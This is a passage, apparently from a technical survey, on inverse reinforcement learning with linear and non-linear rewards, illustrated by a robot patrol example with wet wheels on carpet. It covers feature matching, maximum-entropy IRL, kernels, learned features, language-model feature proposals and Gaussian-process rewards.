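This gives 1/4 for dry tiles, −1/4 when one feature is present and −3/4 for wet carpet. The true values are 0, 0 and −1, so the fit is off by 1/4 at all four spots. No linear fit has a smaller maximum error. If we add the rewards for wet carpet and dry tiles and subtract those for wet tiles and dry carpet, any linear function gives 0, while the owner's reward gives −1. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more.

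For two policies with equal feature expectations, the linear parts of their values cancel and only the errors remain:

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_E) = E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] - E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big]$$

Each sum lies between $-\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ and $\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap can be as large as $2\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Policies A and B reach this limit. The true reward is 1/4 lower than the fit at each of A's spots and 1/4 higher at each of B's, so the difference is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 at every step.

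The order notation omits the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 1/4 becomes a loss of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, and a loss of 50 with 0.99. Rewards also add up over time, so it is fairer to compare the loss with the full range of values. The worst possible policy is to stay on wet carpet forever, and a learner that matches the expert's features perfectly can still lose half as much as that policy does. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is reasonable if the error is tiny but not if the features leave out the only thing the owner cares about.

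Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the danger from the expert's side, assuming that the reward is linear in a full list of features, of which the learner sees only some. Their "teaching risk" is the most that a change of length 1 in the features can affect the true reward without being visible to the learner. Two policies that look the same to the learner can differ in true reward by at most this risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the patrol, the full list would include "wet wheels on carpet" as a third feature with weight −1. The learner doesn't see it, so the teaching risk is 1, the highest value possible for weights of length 1.

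They also show that an optimal demonstration may not be the best one to give. Their example is a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, where the learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right end, but the learner can't distinguish it from its mirror image, which goes to the left end. An expert who stays around the middle limits the harm from such a mix-up. In the patrol example, the owner can do even better by demonstrating a policy that always stays on dry tiles. This policy is no worse than B, and no other policy has average features of (0, 0).

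A linear reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour for the wrong reason. On delivery trips in the first building, the owner crosses the carpet on dry days and goes round it on wet ones. No linear reward equals the owner's, but a reward of 0.2 for every step with wet wheels leads to the same routes. On a wet day, the wet steps that the two routes share cancel out, but the long route has one more. That step is worth 0.162 after discounting and raises the long route's total from 0.729 to 0.891, above the 0.81 for the short route. Any linear reward that makes both of the owner's choices strictly best has to reward wet wheels. The carpet penalty must stay below 0.09 to keep the dry crossing worthwhile, which is too small to justify the detour on wet days, so the reward for the extra wet step has to make up the difference. The robot would match the owner perfectly in this building, but it would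 still take the detour on wet days if someone replaced the carpet with tiles.

### Matching as a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wanted a learner that could do better than a poor expert. They treat the problem as a game between the learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert:

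$$\max_{\psi} \min_{w} \; \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big]$$

Here $\psi$ is a mixture of policies. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The learner can always achieve a value of at least 0 because, for any weights, some policy does at least as well as the expert. If a policy has more of every good feature than the expert, the value is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

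Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's features with the expert's, and multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead on that feature. This shifts weight toward the features where the policy is behind. At the end, the algorithm mixes the policies from all rounds equally. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations required for the guarantee both grow with $\log k$ rather than $k \log k$. They believe that the lower number of demonstrations also applies to the projection algorithm.

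In a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road, one expert drove fast and ignored other cars. The expert and the projection algorithm each had 1.1 collisions per second, while the game-based learner had 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash. The projection algorithm matched this expert's 2.23 collisions per second, while the game-based learner had none. But the game-based learner got the same results as in this second case when it had no expert, so its good driving there came from the designer's knowledge of which features were bad, and the demonstrations seem to have added nothing.

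This knowledge concerns each feature separately, so it can't make up for a missing interaction. Suppose the designer marks both wet wheels and carpet as bad, and the owner again demonstrates B. A policy that spends 40% of its time on wet carpet and 60% on dry tiles has less of both features than the owner. It beats the owner under every reward that the game allows, yet it loses 0.4 reward per step while the owner's policy loses none. On the patrol, the algorithm would find dry tiles and avoid this, but another floor might not offer that option. Syed and Schapire do state the error term in full in their guarantee, as $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error of the best linear reward.

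### The least committed distribution over paths

When many policies match the expert's features, Abbeel and Ng have no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that shows no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. If actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

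$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the feature totals of path $\zeta$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The slope of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the learner raises the weight of any feature that it has too little of and stops when the totals match. The overall size of $w$ does the work of β, since an expert who chooses almost at random produces small weights.

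The maximum-entropy IRL formula resembles the Boltzmann model but assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them start with the same road. The Boltzmann model gives each first road a probability of 50%, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

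Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments and 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.7% for the best version of the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. For nearly half the trips, the prediction matched less than 90% of the route. The features describe speed, lanes and turns separately, so the model could not represent a driver who avoids left turns only on busy roads. This could explain some of the misses, but so could many other things.

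Ziebart and colleagues handled random outcomes with an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later presented an exact algorithm for the original model and found that it learned rewards better than the approximate algorithms.

Maximum entropy removes the dependence on the starting policy, but it cannot recover the interaction between wet and carpet. On the patrol, the probability of a path is a product of one factor for each wet step and one for each carpet step, so the two features are independent under the model. To match the owner's feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5), the learned policy visits each of the four spots 25% of the time and incurs an average penalty of 0.25 per step. The weights that produce this policy are $w$ = (0, 0), which imply that the owner has no preference among the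 spots, even though the owner avoided wet carpet at every step.

### Interactions, totals and order

So far the difficulty has been an interaction between features within one state. The owner's reward is still an ordinary function of the state, and a policy's value is linear in its occupancy, the discounted time it spends in each state, but not in "wet" and "carpet". A learner that matched the time spent at each of the four spots would tell A from B. Other things people care about don't fit this pattern, and richer features for single states can't always represent them.

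How much an owner cares about a total may not be proportional to it. Suppose the carpet can absorb one wet step per trip, but a second one leaves a stain. One robot takes a single wet step on every trip. Another takes two on half its trips and none on the others. Both average one wet step per trip (ignoring discounting), so even a feature for "wet wheels on carpet" has the same expectation for both. But only the second robot leaves stains, because the harm depends on the total within each trip.

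If the owner instead pays a cleaning company that charges for any monthly average above one wet step per trip, the two robots cost the same. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) separates these cases by where the non-linear function $f$ is applied. If $G_i$ is the discounted total of quantity $i$ in one run, the stain corresponds to $E[f(G_1, \dots, G_k)]$ and the cleaning bill to $f(E[G_1], \dots, E[G_k])$. The second form depends only on expected totals, so if those totals are the learner's features, matching $\mu$ also matches the owner's valuation, whatever the shape of $f$. Feature matching therefore works for some non-linear objectives, but not for the stains.

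*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward cannot express every goal about expected totals. For any fixed reward, some non-random policy is optimal. But if the goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible over the floor, every non-random policy may fail to achieve it. Matching an expert's occupancy is also a goal of this kind. The paper's method handles such goals by changing the reward from round to round and averaging the resulting policies, much as the projection algorithm does.

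Order can matter too. Suppose the learner records only where the robot is, and one corridor has just been mopped. The robot leaves marks if it drives through the corridor and then over the carpet, but not if it crosses the carpet first. Apart from discounting, the two trips have the same totals for every location. A reward machine can express the difference by adding a small memory that changes with events and letting the reward depend on it. Here the memory needs two values, "dry" and "wet", and it switches to "wet" in the mopped corridor.

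Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating a goal, asking whether each could reproduce every ranking of policies that another could. They proved that reward machines and non-linear functions of expected total reward can each express tasks that the other cannot. They suspect that none of the most general options, which can express everything the less general ones can, is practical to optimise in general.

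In the mopped corridor example, a designer can add a memory of where the robot has been to the state description, as the "wheels wet" feature does. The reward then depends only on the current state, and the order of events no longer matters separately. The reward must still account for the interaction between wet wheels and carpet.

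## Adding or learning features so that the reward stays linear

The simplest way to handle the interaction between wet wheels and carpet is for the designer to keep Abbeel and Ng's method and add a third feature, wet × carpet, which is 1 when the robot is on carpet with wet wheels and 0 otherwise. Policy A then has average features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and policy B has (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the learner can tell them apart. The owner's reward also becomes linear in the features, with weights (0, 0, −1).

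Suppose again that the owner demonstrates B and the projection algorithm starts on dry tiles. As before, its first guess sends the robot to wet carpet. This time, however, the closest mixture spends a third of its runs there and leaves the weights at (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). The negative weight on the product makes the next policy avoid wet carpet. The three averages together determine how much time a policy spends at each spot, so only a policy that never enters wet carpet can match the owner exactly. (Those weights also rate dry tiles no higher than wet carpet, because the owner visited neither. Matching the owner's behaviour still doesn't recover the owner's reward.)

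The designer had to know which product to add. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) makes the general point that linear feature matching often fails to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone designs the features very carefully. A designer who doesn't know what matters could try adding every product.

### What extra features cost

Ten yes/no features form 45 pairs, so adding all the pairs gives 55 features. Adding every combination gives 1,023, which is enough to represent any reward that depends on the original ten, up to a constant. Abbeel and Ng prove that with $k$ features, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

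$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The table uses ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number that is enough for a learner that minimises the largest gap in any single feature, rather than the Euclidean distance between the two lists of totals.

| Features | $k$ | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Bound for the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 10 | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
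| With all pairs | 55 | 8.5 million | 154,000 |
| With all combinations | 1,023 | 217 million | 212,000 |

The difference between the columns comes from one step in the proof. The chance that the estimated total of a given feature is off by more than $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$, so the chance that any of the $k$ estimates is that far off is at most $2ke^{-2\tau^2 m}$. Up to this point, the number of demonstrations $m$ only has to grow with $\ln k$. But the Euclidean distance can be $\sqrt{k}$ times the largest single error. To keep it small, Abbeel and Ng require each estimate to be $\sqrt{k}$ times more accurate, which takes $k$ times as many demonstrations. This step is avoidable because they assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any feature's estimated total. In the guarantee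 for Syed and Schapire's game-based method, $m$ grows only with $\ln k$.

Both columns describe the worst case. In practice the learner needs far fewer demonstrations, as the grid experiment showed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which of the 64 features had non-zero weights, so irrelevant features do increase the number of demonstrations needed, though by much less than the bound suggests.

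Larger weights can also increase the number of demonstrations needed, which the logarithmic bound does not show. A penalty of 1 that applies only to dry tiles, written with these products, is $-1 + \text{wet} + \text{carpet} - \text{wet} \times \text{carpet}$. Apart from the constant, the absolute values of the weights sum to 3, so the designer has to divide the reward by three to satisfy the assumption. Reaching the same absolute accuracy in the original reward then takes nine times as many demonstrations.

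### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel lets a learner use a very long list of features without writing it out. It is a function $\kappa(s,s')$ that measures how similar two states are and equals $\phi(s) \cdot \phi(s')$ for some list of features $\phi$, which may be infinitely long. The average of $\phi$ over the states that a policy visits is the policy's mean embedding. To compute the distance between two mean embeddings, the learner needs only average similarities:

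$$\|\mu_\pi - \mu_E\|^2 = E[\kappa(s,s')] - 2E[\kappa(s,t)] + E[\kappa(t,t')]$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from the states the learner visits, and $t$ and $t'$ are draws from the expert's. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

In the patrol example, suppose two spots have a similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0.5 if they differ in one feature, and 0.25 if they differ in both. Two draws from policy A are the same spot half the time and otherwise differ in both features, so their average similarity is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. The average for policy B is also 0.625. A draw from A and a draw from B always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.5. The squared distance between the policies is $0.625 - 2 \times 0.5 + 0.625 = 0.25$, so the distance is 0.5. The kernel therefore separates the two policies even though nobody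 listed wet × carpet as a feature.

If the distance is zero, every function that the kernel can represent has the same average under both policies. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a general principle that includes this case. If a class of functions contains the true reward, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than the largest gap between their averages for any function in the class. For a kernel, the gap in average reward is at most the distance times the norm of the reward. The norm is large when the reward changes sharply between similar states. The owner's reward has a norm of 4/3, so the bound is 0.67 per step, compared with an actual gap of 0.5 between A and B.

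Kim and Park (2018) built an imitation learner on this idea in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*. The learner adjusts its policy to bring the distribution of states and actions it visits closer to the expert's, as measured by the kernel.

With a kernel, the error in an estimated mean embedding shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ however many features there are, but the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the reward's norm. With ten yes/no features and the same halving rule, a reward that penalises one exact combination of all ten has a norm of 4.2, so the same guarantee requires about ten times as many demonstrations as with two features. The designer must also choose the measure of similarity. If a differing feature lowers similarity to 0.9 instead of 0.5, the distance between A and B drops to 0.1, and the noise in a small set of demonstrations could hide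 it.

### Learned features with a linear last layer

When the state is a screen image, a designer can't list useful products of features, and comparing pixels measures similarity poorly. A neural network can learn the features instead. The reward remains a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so most of the mathematics for linear rewards still applies.

Successor features are the feature expectations that follow a particular state and action:

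$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \phi(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big]$$

The value of the action under policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$. The delivery robot's features are wet, carpet, wet × carpet and delivery. If it crosses the carpet on a wet day, the successor features at the entrance are (1.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.81), and the owner's weights of (0, 0, −1, 1) give a value of −0.09. If the owner's weights change, one dot product gives the new value of the same trip. A network can learn $\psi$ from single steps, because the successor features of a state equal its own features plus $\gamma$ times the successor features of the next state.

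Jain and colleagues use this to match an expert without solving a new planning problem for each guess at the reward. They set the weights to the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, as the projection algorithm does, and use the learned $\psi$ to adjust the policy in the direction that raises its value under those weights. A separate part of the system learns the features. They compared six ways of doing this, and the best was to train the features to predict the next state from the current state and action.

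The experiments covered ten simulated control tasks, including walking with two or four legs. The learner saw one demonstration of each task, which included the expert's states but not its actions. Over ten random seeds, its average return was 16% higher than that of competing methods, some of which did see the actions. The return measures performance, however, and the method does not output a reward for use elsewhere. The difference that serves as the weights would be zero if the learner matched the expert perfectly.

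Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, without privileged information, one generally can't guarantee that learned features are rich enough to represent the expert's reward. They expect features that distinguish many behaviours to be rich enough, and take their results as support. High returns on ten tasks are encouraging, but they don't show whether the expert's reward is a linear function of the features.

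In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each new candidate reward requires planning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this with a method called Bayesian REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked. A network first compresses the game screen into 64 features. It trains on several tasks at once, such as predicting the next state, inferring the action between two states, estimating how far apart two moments are, and reproducing the ranking. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and sample only the weights of the last layer. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the features over demonstration $i$, the probability that demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$ is

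$$P(i \prec j \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j)}{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_i) + \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j)}$$

Here β represents confidence in the ranking. The method computes each $\Phi_i$ once, so with 12 demonstrations, testing a new $w$ takes 12 dot products of 64-number vectors and no planning. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, while a single sample with standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

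Policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best of the 12 demonstrations on all five Atari games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the learned policy averaged 391. The learner had no direct access to the score, but the 66 pairwise rankings came from the true scores, so they were more reliable than those a person watching the games might provide.

A linear last layer also makes it easy to evaluate a policy under the whole posterior. One estimate of the policy's feature totals, multiplied by all the sampled weights, gives the full distribution of its predicted return. Brown and colleagues used this to look for policies that exploit errors in the learned reward:

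| Policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, takes no action | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, worst of four partly trained policies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

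Better demonstrations tended to be longer games, which probably led the learner to reward survival. In Beam Rider, a policy that takes no action lasted almost 100,000 steps and had the highest predicted mean, but its low 5th percentile indicated the problem. The same test failed in Breakout, where a policy that never releases the ball had a higher 5th percentile than one that scores points, and the best policy appeared the riskiest. Adding one ranked game from each of these two extreme policies corrected the order. The posterior therefore helped show where to ask for more rankings, but a user who relied on the 5th percentile alone would have rejected the best policy.

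The posterior covers only uncertainty about the weights, since every sample uses the same 64 features. When wet and carpet are the patrol's only features, policies A and B have identical feature totals. All 100,000 samples would therefore give them identical returns, and the posterior would assign probability 1 to the two policies being equally good.

Training a network to predict or reconstruct states doesn't rule this out, because features can contain all the information about a state and still be unable to express the reward as a weighted sum. On the patrol, wet and carpet describe the robot's state completely, so a network with a non-linear decoder could reconstruct every state from these two numbers without a feature for their product. A network with 64 outputs will often include some useful combinations anyway, but these training tasks don't guarantee that it includes the ones the expert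 cares about. The rankings can help if they happen to depend on the missing combination.

### Asking people for the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the robot ask for a feature when its current list seems inadequate. A person corrects the robot by pushing its arm, and the robot estimates β for the push. If no weighting of the known features makes the push look sensible, the estimate is low, and the robot asks the person to teach a new feature. (A clumsy push can lower the estimate too.)

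The person teaches with feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

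Bobu and colleagues compared this with a neural version of maximum-entropy IRL on a robot arm, in three tasks that each had one missing feature. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations. In a user study in simulation, 12 people with technical backgrounds each taught three features, with ten traces for each. The rewards learned with their features were better than those the neural method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

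This is good evidence that people can teach a feature they have in mind. But the researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify which features the robot is missing. Some features were also hard to learn. The network learned only the rough shape of a feature that penalised passing between two objects, and training on positions and orientations together produced spurious correlations. A person may also not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

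The network needs varied traces to learn an interaction, such as the one between wet wheels and carpet. If the delivery robot's owner only moves the wet robot from carpet to tiles, the network could learn the feature "on carpet" and ignore whether the wheels are wet. The owner also has to provide traces in which the robot stays on the carpet and the feature weakens as its wheels dry.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. A person first teaches the features one by one and then demonstrates how to combine them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* has the robot look for gaps in the demonstrations. If people care about a feature and demonstrate it well, its value should vary little between demonstrations, so the robot asks about features whose values vary widely. The robot recovered the reward better with these questions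 than with random ones. But it can measure variation only in features it already has, so this test can't reveal a missing one.

### Asking a language model

Language models are a cheaper source of features, since they have learned from a great deal of writing about what matters in everyday tasks. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use one in a loop called ALGAE:

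1. Fit weights for the current features to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Compute the robot's best path under that reward.
3. Give the language model this path and a demonstration, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
4. Ask the model for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

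The code can combine measurements in any way, so the model could propose "wheels wet and on carpet" as a single feature for the delivery robot, and the reward would still be linear in the listed features.

In one test, a simulated arm carrying coffee had to learn to keep away from a laptop. When Peng and colleagues moved the laptop after training, ALGAE's paths scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. A reward learned directly from the 97 numbers that describe the state scored 0.38, and one written by the language model alone scored 0.61. In the corresponding test for distance from a person, ALGAE and the language model's own reward both scored 0.53. Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when to stop the loop, which a real robot could not do. They note that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the user wants.

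ALGAE only adds features, so its list can fill up with irrelevant or overly specific ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which starts from a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can add a laptop feature, broaden it to all electronics and remove features that don't matter. In a simulated navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. When the robot only had to add a feature, both scored 1.00.

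Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding their intent. The researchers chose the preferences that participants taught the arm, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model can easily guess these. A robot most needs to learn from its owner when preferences are personal or counterintuitive, but the method breaks down for such preferences, according to the paper.

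Removing a feature is risky if the language model is wrong about it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps every part of the state available. A language model marks the parts that seem irrelevant to an instruction, and training adds a penalty if the reward changes when those parts do. Strong evidence in the demonstrations can then override a wrong mark. The paper reports results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The reward is a neural network, so the method gives up the linear form. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) also gives it up, and uses language models to write and refine the whole reward as code that people can inspect.

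A loop like ALGAE can also stop too early. Suppose the delivery robot starts with only wet and carpet as features and learns the reward for wet wheels that reproduces the owner's routes in the first building. The robot's path then matches the demonstration, so the language model has no difference to explain and the loop ends. An owner who intervenes only when the robot goes wrong would have nothing to correct either. The missing feature would become apparent only when the surroundings changed.

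## Learning the reward as a non-linear function

A designer can also keep wet and carpet as the only inputs and let the reward be a more flexible function of them. A rule such as "−1 if both are present, otherwise 0" is then a candidate even if the designer didn't suspect that the combination matters. But the set of candidates is much larger, so the learner needs more help choosing among them.

### New features from the planner's mistakes

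Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extend a linear method called maximum margin planning. The linear method gives every cell of a map a cost, which is a negative reward. It looks for costs that make the path a person demonstrated cheaper than every other path by a margin, and the margin is wider for paths that differ more from the person's. If no weighting of the features achieves this, their algorithm, MMPBoost, builds a new feature from the planner's mistakes:

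1. Fit a linear cost to the current features.
2. Make every cell off the demonstrated path slightly cheaper and let the planner find the cheapest path.
3. Label the cells on the planner's path +1 and the cells on the person's path −1.
4. Train a classifier to predict these labels from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell, add its output as a new feature, and start again.

In the patrol example, suppose the owner demonstrates policy B, which divides its time between wet tiles and dry carpet, and the planner picks wet carpet. A decision tree with two splits can then learn to output +1 for wet wheels on carpet and −1 elsewhere, which captures the missing interaction. Trees with a single split would fail however many rounds the algorithm runs, because any sum of them is a function of wetness plus a function of floor type.

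Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost on aerial photographs on which people had drawn paths. The learner's only inputs were the grey level of each pixel, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. The linear method produced paths almost no better than straight lines. MMPBoost matched the human paths well on a region it had not trained on, and the first feature it built mostly detected roads. MMPBoost also beat a linear learner that had extra features engineered for these images.

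In another test, an operator drove a large robot over several kilometres of rough terrain. After a few rounds, MMPBoost's paths were closer to the operator's than the paths from a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. MMPBoost started from the engineers' features, so it benefited from their work. The comparison seems to use the same 301 examples that the learner trained on, in which case overfitting could explain part of its lead.

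*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2010) describes FIRL, a method that combines simple components from a large collection into logical conjunctions, such as "wheels wet and on carpet", and uses these as features. FIRL returns these features along with the reward, so a user can apply the reward in any environment where the components are defined. MMPBoost's classifiers use only the demonstrated path and the planner's current path, while FIRL uses the whole state space when it fits the reward. The paper presents this as an advantage because a new feature also affects states that neither path visits.

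Choi and Kim developed a related method in 2013 that learns the conjunctions and the reward under a single objective. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that such a reward is constant within each region the conjunctions define. This suits a penalty for wet wheels on carpet, but a penalty that grows smoothly as the robot approaches a person would have to be approximated by many small steps.

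### Gaussian processes

MMPBoost and FIRL also assume that the expert acts optimally. A year after FIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a non-linear reward with an expert who makes mistakes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Their method, GPIRL, measures the similarity of two states with a kernel:

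$$\kappa(x, x') = v \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \ell_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of feature $k$, $v$ sets the overall size of the rewards, and $\ell_k$ is the relevance of feature $k$. If $\ell_k$ is zero, states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward. GPIRL chooses $v$, the relevances and the rewards at a set of reference states to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the reward simple. It uses the maximum-entropy model of the expert, so $v$ partly replaces β.

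The kernel also determines the reward the learner predicts for states the expert never visited. Suppose the learner has inferred a reward of −1 for wet carpet and 0 for wet tiles and dry carpet, but has no evidence about dry tiles. With a prior mean of zero and the same relevance $\ell$ for both features, the predicted reward for dry tiles is $e^{-\ell}$. This is 0.90 for a relevance of 0.1, 0.37 for a relevance of 1 and 0.02 for a relevance of 4, while the owner's true reward is 0. With a low relevance, GPIRL in effect continues the linear trend from the other three spots.

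Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a grid of 32 × 32 cells with coloured objects. The reward was positive within three cells of one colour if a second colour was within two cells, and negative if it was not. It was zero everywhere else, and the other colours had no effect on it. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the policy for the learned reward was as good as the policy for the true one. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward was consistently worse. FIRL was also worse, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes. In one case it learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

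They also tested every learned reward in four new environments with the objects rearranged, and repeated each test eight times. The transfer tests were most informative on a simulated highway, where the driver went as fast as possible but avoided driving at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. On the roads where the methods had learned, GPIRL was only modestly better than the others if the features were discrete, but on new roads it was much better. A linear reward could account for most of the driving on the original roads without representing the interaction between speed and distance from police.

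The tests favoured GPIRL because Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are difficult for linear rewards. They expect linear methods to do about as well when someone already knows good features. GPIRL can also converge to a local optimum, and with one of its kernels it needed several random restarts to find a good solution reliably. The computation time for each step grows with the cube of the number of reference states, so complicated rewards become slow to learn.

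### From matching features to matching occupancy

A neural network can represent complicated rewards more cheaply, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that it fits into the maximum-entropy method with little change. The derivation starts from the probability of a path, which is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Let $\rho_E(s)$ be the average number of visits to state $s$ in the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is then

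$$L = \sum_s \rho_E(s)\, r(s) - \ln Z(r)$$

If $r(s)$ rises slightly, the first term rises in proportion to $\rho_E(s)$. The term $\ln Z$ rises in proportion to $\rho_r(s)$, the average number of visits that the model itself predicts. The slope with respect to the reward of one state is therefore $\rho_E(s) - \rho_r(s)$. If the network's weights are $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\rho_E(s) - \rho_r(s)\big)\, \frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

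The learner raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of states that the expert visits less often. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, converts these changes into changes in the network's weights. For a linear reward, the derivative of the reward with respect to the weights, $\partial r/\partial w$, is the list of features $\phi(s)$, and the gradient reduces to Ziebart and colleagues' difference in average features.

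The patrol shows what the linear version loses. Suppose the owner demonstrates B and the reward starts at zero everywhere:

| Spot | Owner's visits | Model's visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet wheels on carpet | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Wet wheels on tiles | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Dry wheels on carpet | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Dry wheels on tiles | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |

The slope for the weight on "wet" is the sum of the differences at the two wet spots, which is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The slope for "carpet" is also 0, which is why both weights stayed at zero when maximum-entropy IRL used a linear reward. A network with an internal unit that responds only to wet wheels on carpet has a slope of −0.25 for that unit's weight, so it begins to penalise the combination. If every state has its own reward value, the slopes vanish only when the visits agree at every state. Matching average features has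 then become matching occupancy. (A small network can still stop early, at a point where the remaining differences cancel in the slope of every weight.)

Exact matching is impossible here with finite rewards, because the owner never drives on wet carpet and the likelihood keeps improving as the reward for wet carpet falls towards minus infinity. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty on large network weights. In the patrol, we can instead penalise the rewards by 0.005 times the sum of their squares. The rewards then settle at 1.68 for the two spots that the owner visits and −1.68 for the other two, and the model visits wet carpet 1.7% of the time. If the penalty is ten times stronger, the rewards shrink to 0.82 and −0.82, and the visits to wet carpet rise to 8.2%.

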